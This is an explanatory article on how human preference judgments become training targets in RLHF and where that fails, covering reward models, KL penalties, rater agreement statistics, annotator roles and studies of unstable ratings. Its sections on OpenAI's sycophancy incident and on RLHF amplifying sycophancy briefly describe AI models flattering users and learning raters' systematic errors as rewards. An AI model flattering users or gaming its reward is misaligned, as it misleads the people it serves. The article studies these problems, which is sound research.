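# Human feedback as ground truth in AI alignment: the assumptions and where they fail in production

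## How human judgments are turned into a training target

Human feedback is any judgment a person makes about an AI system's output that developers then use to train or test the system. It can be a choice between two answers, a score out of seven, an edit, or a tap on a thumbs-up button. Developers of language models came to depend on it because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as faithful summaries and tactful replies, can't be defined in code, but most people can look at two replies and pick one. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

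Ground truth is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. A request for advice has no ready-made correct answer, unlike a sum, so developers commonly use the pooled judgments of many people instead. This practice rests on assumptions about people and statistics that are hard to examine without knowing what happens to the judgments after they are collected.

### From a choice to a score

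The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already answer questions. Developers make this model by taking a language model that only continues text and training it on example answers written by people or other models.

Developers take a prompt, such as a question about how long to boil an egg, and have the model generate two or more answers. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or someone using the product, reads them and picks the best one. Lambert points out that this choice records only which answer was better than the others, and that all of them may be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Annotators on an early Anthropic project chose from eight grades of preference, but the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training on it.

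A computer cannot maximise a pile of choices, so the next step fits scores to them. This needs a theory of how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

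Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers to it, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference $t$ between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. Equal scores give $y$ a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the egg question would leave the predicted choices unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and a 7 on one prompt is not comparable with a 7 on another.

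The reward model, which supplies these scores, is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. The reward model thus learns to give high probability to the choices that raters made. If seven raters in ten prefer one answer to the other, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.85.

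For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only on example summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests. Annotators preferred the answers of a small version of the new model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

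### From a score to a trained model

Once the reward model exists, training can continue without human raters. The model being trained, called the policy, is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that score highly. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

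Left to itself, the algorithm would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the goal for each prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

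The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is its distribution over answers to prompt $x$. The starting model is $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The term with $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the starting model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the answers $y$ that the new policy gives, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy can move further to get high scores.

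Older papers may use $\beta$ differently. Stiennon and colleagues multiply the KL term by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means weak optimization pressure. They included the term to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

In theory, this problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher. B's share rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$, 69% with $\beta = 3$, and 94% with $\beta = 5$, although the raters' opinion of the two answers is the same in all three cases. Real training runs are similarly sensitive. When Stiennon and colleagues halved the weight on the KL term from 0.10 to 0.05, with the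 same reward model, the divergence rose from 3.8 to 19.

A cruder method uses the reward model without further training. It draws $N$ answers, scores them all and shows the user the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ increases the optimization pressure.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that fits the policy directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. The method still uses the Bradley-Terry model of those choices, but it rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy itself. An answer's reward is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

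### Measuring agreement between raters

Raters who are judging the same quality should mostly agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. In the Reddit project, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset of the comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 95% on those they had discussed. For InstructGPT, agreement was 72.6% among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group who had not taken the screening test, which doesn't fit the idea that screening increases agreement.

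Percentage agreement can make annotators look more consistent than they are. If two annotators check the same 100 answers for harmful content, each might flag five, with only one in common. They agree on that one and on the 91 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 92%. But they agree on only one of the nine answers that at least one of them flagged. Two people who each flagged 5% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time on average.

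Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In the example kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Comparisons between two answers are less treacherous, because chance agreement is close to one half if each position wins about equally often. On that assumption the rates from the two OpenAI projects correspond to kappas of roughly 0.44 to 0.55, well above chance and a long way from unanimity. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons on which someone was indifferent when they measured agreement between annotators and researchers, which probably pushed that rate up. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic as kappa but copes with more than two raters, missing judgments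 and numerical scales.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure reliability. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. If the items contribute a variance of 1 and everything else contributes 3, the ICC is 0.25. Averaging four raters reduces the 3 to 0.75, which raises the ICC to 0.57. A published ICC may be for one rater or for an average of several, and the two values can differ widely for the same data.

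High agreement among raters is desirable only if there is one right answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Coyne argues that the usual agreement statistics are inappropriate when raters are supposed to represent a divided public.

### Three settings for collecting feedback

In a controlled study, researchers recruit a small group, choose the items and supervise the work closely. The Reddit project was close to this, although it found its annotators through a freelancing site and two labelling firms. The annotators earned an hourly wage. They practised on shared examples, sometimes with an immediate explanation of which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and could raise hard cases in a chat room. Most comparisons went to a single annotator because the team wanted as many labels as possible, but between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a common pool, which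 let the researchers measure agreement. Where three people had judged the same pair, the majority verdict matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator.

A paid annotation programme does this on a larger scale, usually through a vendor that sits between the developer and the annotators, who may number in the thousands. InstructGPT was an early, small case, in which about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, yielding six to 36 pairs for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". According to Lambert, buyers and vendors now negotiate long written instructions, the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Buyers expect to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones because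 of poor quality. The number of people who see each item depends on the contract, and companies rarely publish such details.

In a live product, the users who ask the questions also judge the answers. They are not paid, instructed or trained, and they respond when they choose to. A user signal is anything they do that developers read as approval or disapproval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Normally only the person in the conversation sees each answer, so there is no second judgment to compare with theirs. OpenAI instead gives an updated model to a small number of users and looks at their reactions in aggregate, alongside automated tests and hands-on trials by its staff.

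### What still rests on human judgment in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's November 2026 edition describes it alongside two other methods, training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, a program scores the answers, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. The reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste, though people still choose the problems and decide what counts as solving them. Shapira and colleagues attribute a checker's errors to bad specification, whereas they trace bias in a learned reward to the people who gave the feedback. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check correctness does not determine what to reward or by how much. Developers may also care about style and length.

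Most writing, advice and research can't be checked automatically, so developers have turned to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that an AI grader scores one by one before a formula combines the scores into a single reward. How far this removes people depends on where the rubric and the grader came from. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each research question, rewarding it when the rubric ranks the report that annotators preferred above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the AI judge on recorded preferences between pairs of answers. Both methods still depend on pairwise comparisons, though less directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*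 (2026) instead trains its grader on machine-generated labels, using the median of the scores that several leading AI models gave.

Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic still describe a role for people. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes training towards the values in a written constitution. It also says the company uses workers from outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither document gives the weight of each component, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown.

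Developers also vary in how much they use human judgment in testing. Anthropic ran only automated tests of Opus 5's chemical and biological capabilities, with no expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) and no trials with human participants, reasoning that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of an earlier one. OpenAI, by contrast, described a release process in which experienced staff spend significant time talking to each new model to see whether it feels right, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check".

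## What must hold for feedback to count as ground truth

Suppose nine annotators prefer a blunt answer and a tenth prefers a gentle one. Whether the tenth made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators. Coyne describes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. Developers rarely say which role they intend, and some mix the roles.

In the extension role, annotators stand in for the designers, who can't judge every answer themselves. The designers may overrule them at will, because the aim is only to reproduce what the designers think. In the evidence role, annotators tell the designers something they may not know, such as the safe dose of a medicine or whether a community finds a word offensive. A designer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. In the authority role, the designers have to follow the annotators' verdict even if nobody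 can show that it is correct. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have that authority. A group might, if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the company had agreed to follow its decisions.

The roles call for different people and different checks:

| Role | What counts as an error | Whom to ask | Should annotators agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A verdict the designers would not have given | People who judge as the designers do | Yes, with the designers and with each other |
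| Evidence about a fact | A false verdict | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A verdict that misreports those views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not necessarily |
| Authority | Only a verdict outside any reasonable reading of the question | A random, representative sample | Not necessarily |

The InstructGPT project mostly used extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidate annotators partly on whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Yet the instructions told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could take to mean harmless by OpenAI's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this kind of confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low. Anthropic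 let its early annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement, which suits the evidence role. But it discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, so their judgments were not fully independent of the company's.

Extension and authority contradict each other. A company that recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with its staff has kept the decision for itself. Evidence and authority are more compatible. People can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. Coyne recommends a separate annotation process for each quality a developer cares about. Designers could choose the model's tone according to their taste, knowledgeable annotators could check what it says about drug doses, and a representative panel could decide whether it should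 say who won a disputed election.

### Seven assumptions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find three assumptions built into RLHF: people have a preference between answers, the annotation task captures it, and pooling the responses recovers the truth when people disagree. Pooling itself depends on several further conditions, so the full list is longer:

1. **The rater has a preference.** There is something to measure before anyone asks. Annotators have to rate routine greetings too, and may not care about them either way.
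2. **The question captures it.** If "helpful" means informative to one rater and comforting to another, they are answering different questions.
3. **The rater can judge the answer.** Someone who wants working code but can't read it may still pick the broken program.
4. **The rater reports sincerely.** An annotator paid by the item could earn more by clicking at random.
5. **Errors are independent and of known form.** One rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and the training method correctly describes how mistakes arise. The Bradley-Terry model treats them as random, and as more common when two answers are close in quality.
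6. **People can be pooled into one score.** A reward model gives each answer a single number. If half of the raters want two lines and half want two pages, a one-page answer may suit nobody.
7. **Those asked stand for those affected.** The contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT may not share the tastes of the people who use such a model.

How much each assumption matters depends on the annotators' role. Annotators who apply the designers' judgment on their behalf need a good sense of the designers' preferences, but they don't need preferences of their own and needn't resemble the public. For factual questions, annotators need above all to be able to judge the answer. If the annotators are a panel with authority to decide, they have to be sincere and representative, and someone has to justify the rule that combines their votes.

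The assumptions can also hold for only some tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet their conditions, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are less sure about questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where people may form a view only when asked.

### Why averaging works, and when it fails

No single rater has to be reliable if errors are independent. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of an odd number $n$ of raters is then right with probability

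$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ raters are right, and the sum covers every case in which a majority is right. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three raters, 92% with 11, and over 99.99% with 101. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem, and Coyne cites similar reasoning to support majority votes on factual questions. Training a reward model can provide some of the same benefit when only one annotator sees each pair, because it fits one set of scores to many similar pairs.

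The same formula gives the opposite result when most raters share a misconception, so each extra pair of raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of people believe the wrong answer to a question, a majority vote of three raters is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Shared misconceptions are hard to spot from the raters' overall accuracy. Suppose three quarters of the questions in a batch are ordinary ones that each rater gets right 80% of the time, and the rest involve a popular misconception and each rater gets them right only 40% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 raters is right on only about 75% of the batch, barely better than one person. Measuring agreement wouldn't help either. Two raters would agree on 64% of this batch, compared with 58% if they had a 70% chance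 of being right on every question, so the batch with the misconception would look slightly more reliable.

Averaging scores has a similar limit. If each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error in the average of $n$ raters has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging over more raters reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.1, a thousand raters do no better than ten independent ones would. Raters can share errors because they went to similar schools or read the same news. In a paid annotation programme they also read the same instructions, which helps if the aim is to copy the designers' judgments but makes the raters less useful as a check on them.

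### Separating what people want from how they err

A developer who knew exactly how raters err could correct for it, but ratings don't indicate which choices are errors. Suppose a rater keeps choosing confident medical answers over hesitant ones, even when the confident answer is wrong. The rater may want correct answers and mistake confidence for knowledge, or may prefer confident answers and be choosing exactly what they want. The ratings would be the same in either case, so the developer couldn't tell from them whether to make the model more accurate or more confident.

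Researchers have studied this problem mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. Learning from comparisons is a simple relative, in which the person's only action is to choose an answer. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2015) removes every practical obstacle by assuming unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to work out, even roughly, what that person wants.

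Christiano considers even this version wide open. Even perfectly predicting a person's behaviour would only let a machine copy it, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which makes the error model "the main affair". Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

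Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in mathematical form. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function $R$ gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer who knew everything the person would ever do would still know only the combination:

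$$p(R) = \pi_{\text{human}}$$

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

One might hope to discard such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

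- The person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails every time.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image, $(-p, -R)$, in which the person has the opposite preferences and plans against them. This pair produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

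Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is far more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is weaker, and they leave it as a conjecture. A very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate equally complicated behaviour. A similar argument would seem to rule out using simplicity to find the laws of nature, since a "law" that just lists every event also fits the data. These objections don't apply to the mirror image, because it is about as simple as the original, however complicated the original is.

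Choosing between the explanations requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data, such as that people usually do what gets them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people constantly make them about one another and often reach the same conclusions. They hope that a few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to choose between the explanations.

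The Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF assumes that the answer raters choose more often is the better one and that any mistakes are random. This makes it possible to calculate scores, but the reward model then learns any systematic mistake as a preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating how rational an annotator is likely to have been on each comparison and weighting the judgment accordingly, though someone still has to decide what counts as a rational judgment.

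### How much a slightly wrong model of error matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, so there will always be a mismatch between how people produce judgments and how the learning method assumes they do (misspecification). Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. This mismatch would be manageable if a nearly right model of people always led to nearly right conclusions about what they want.

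A slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to a badly wrong inference about what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all possible policies identically. It proves that for the usual models of behaviour, in which people choose better options more often, arbitrarily small departures from the model can produce errors close to the maximum, because very different rewards can lead to almost the same behaviour. For example, someone who picks A over B 50.5% of the time looks nearly identical to someone who picks it 49.5% of the time, but the inferred rankings are opposite.

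Some mistakes in the model are worse than others. If the method is wrong about the discount rate (how much less people care about a reward because it comes later) or the consequences of actions, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake. A wrong assumption about how noisy people's choices are does not cause this problem, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. In RLHF the factor still matters somewhat, since doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling the optimisation pressure.

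These are worst cases from problems in which a person makes a series of moves. A rater comparing two finished answers makes a single choice, so the results on discounting don't carry over directly. The result about nearly indifferent people is more relevant because it doesn't depend on a series of moves.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure the harm from inferring rewards with the wrong model of a person. In one example, a simulated person on a grid can see at most four steps ahead, so they head for a smaller reward nearby instead of a larger one that is out of sight. A method that assumes the person can see the whole grid infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the larger one. Across the tests, wrongly assuming that people are rational apart from random noise did much more harm than irrationality did when the method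 accounted for it.

A more hopeful answer comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too can construct a tiny bias that ruins the inference, but only by tampering with the person's behaviour at exactly the points that appear in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen by chance. Under an extra condition, they prove that

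$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the numbers that define the true and inferred rewards, $\pi^*$ is how the person really behaves, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model expects them to behave. The left side is the average squared error in the reward, and the right side is proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model tightens the limit on the error in the reward. The condition, log-concavity with strength $c$, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who prefers it switch away. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make them choose vanilla. In simulations and in a test with recordings of people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model also led to only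 small errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and that nobody has shown that log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. The two groups also measure error differently, and two sets of numbers can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders. They therefore disagree largely about which errors are realistic and which matter, and the theorems on both sides can be true.

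An observer can also assume less about people, but will then learn less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. It assumes only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by treating their latest choice as the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better one option is than another. That requires the stronger assumption that the person's choices settle into a pattern where a known formula gives the probability of choosing each option, with better options more likely. In the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person shut it down, the answer likewise depends on how rational the person is.

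RLHF needs the stronger assumption, because training depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

### Testing people instead of only watching them

An AI system that talks to people can change what they experience as well as observe them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when such changes could let the system detect a user's bias. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The system sees the choices but not the results.

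Observing a user's choices is sometimes not enough to tell whether the user is biased. Suppose an option succeeds half of the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The option then seems to this user to succeed 70% of the time. An unbiased user with an option that actually succeeds 70% of the time would behave identically, so no amount of data on their choices could distinguish the two. In simulations with histories of up to 800 choices, several classification methods did no better than chance.

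Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, in which the more a user trusts an option, the more readily they dismiss its failures. They propose testing for this by making the trusted option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon abandons it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two kinds of user became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the system also dictated the choices and after 27 if it didn't. The test can miss biases that don't depend on what the user already believes. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure responds to forced failures just as an unbiased user with worse options would.

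The test doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it starts with a description of how a biased user behaves and only checks whether the user fits it. It is also far from usable. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real users would lose patience long before 16 failures in a row, and they would prohibit systems from faking results. They suggest low-stakes trials with consenting participants, using counter-evidence the participants can verify. An annotation programme could similarly show raters a checked fact that contradicts their verdict and see whether they change it.

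Developers still need to ask people about their values despite these difficulties. A value that nobody holds, and that nobody would endorse even after careful thought, is hard to call a human value. So people are the only original source of information about human values, even when their quick ratings are a poor record of them. Some researchers conclude that developers should ask in better ways. For example, a varied panel could discuss questions, an AI could draft rules from the panel's answers, and the panel could then object to whatever the draft got wrong.

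Others reply that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what the panel would decide, making the meeting unnecessary. But someone would have to check the predictions, and the obvious way is to hold some of the meetings and compare.

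## Whether a rating reflects a stable preference

The first two of the seven assumptions are that a rater has a preference and that the question captures it. Researchers can test both on one person at a time, by asking the same question twice or by rewording it without changing its meaning. Someone with a settled preference should give roughly the same answer each time.

### Answers without a settled opinion

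In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans for their opinion of the Metallic Metals Act, which did not exist. About 70% gave one. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse made the problem famous in 1964 by comparing the same people's answers across repeated interviews. On several political issues, a person's first answer poorly predicted their next one, as if many people had answered at random.

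Other people do care about the question but work out an answer on the spot, using whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called these constructed preferences in a 1995 article. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Wording can also change people's choices, such as when a treatment is described as having a 10% death rate instead of a 90% survival rate.

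These results may not carry over to annotation, because judging two answers on a screen is a more concrete task than giving an opinion on national policy.

### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (most harmful).

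The analysis used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. It counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly the standard deviation of such differences. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One person in PRISM scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

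The PluriHarms percentage overstates how inconsistent the raters were. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request is more harmful than the other. For example, one asks how a school records grades, while the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the rater correctly gave the more harmful request the higher score.

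The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a cleaner test. Of their paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by between 16 and 30. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 5% of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the reactor requests. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have found raising a reactor's power less sinister than ignoring its alarms.

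Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had word-for-word identical answers, and in 44 of those both answers came from the same model. A wider search of PRISM found an inconsistency rate of about 55%, but it probably included different answers to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strictest cases into four categories, each with its own remedy:

| Category | Cases | Example | Proposed remedy |
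|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored at 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored at 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored at 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
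| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored at 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

These numbers do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were already inconsistent. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion.

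It is also unclear whether these raters changed their minds over time, because their scores may be only moments apart. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the duplicates arose when one prompt received two or three identical responses within a conversation, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from separate occasions. A gap of 90 points would be more surprising over such a short time, but a rater who has to score several answers might assume that they are supposed to differ.

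*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people make the same choice when they judge the same answers twice. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had reason to care about the answers. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance.

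A repeat rate of 68% can come from someone with a fairly strong preference. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Two people with the same favourite and the same 80% rate would also agree 68% of the time. The agreement of about 72% between annotators in the early OpenAI projects could therefore come from people who share the same preferences but apply them inconsistently. Only asking the same people the same questions again can separate this inconsistency from real differences between them.

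*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters keep track of their choices. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI answers and then explained some of their decisions. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant, comparing two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate" despite its errors.

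The experiment casts more doubt on the reasons raters give than on their choices. Participants could miss a swap even if their original choice wasn't arbitrary, because the page showed only one answer and they had nothing to compare it with. Some of their explanations still described the answer they had really picked. Annotation programmes record the original choice, which the swap didn't affect.

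### Scoring answers and comparing them

If people have stable preferences, an answer that they score higher than another should also win when they compare the two side by side.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings often didn't reflect a stable preference. Crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 7 or compared them in pairs, and the two methods gave different results for about 60% of 500 pairs. Much of this came from ties, because the study counted a disagreement when two answers had equal scores but one won the comparison. The methods picked opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner. Separate groups of 13 people used the two methods, so some of the conflict was ordinary disagreement between people.

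*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), the closest later replication, removes that last problem by having the same 33 people score and compare the same answers at different times. Their two verdicts matched exactly for 60% of pairs, so disagreement fell to 40%, from about 60% in the earlier study. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer, the verdicts matched for 88%. People reversed their preference on the remaining 12% or so, close to the earlier study's 14%. More often, they saw a difference with one method and none with the other.

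Dsouza and Kovatchev found that a person's scores and comparisons agreed only slightly more often than two people's comparisons of the same pair of answers, which matched exactly 59% of the time. They also found little overlap between the items that caused strong disagreement in scoring and those that caused it in comparisons. Discarding "ambiguous" items after one kind of annotation would therefore leave many that are ambiguous in the other.

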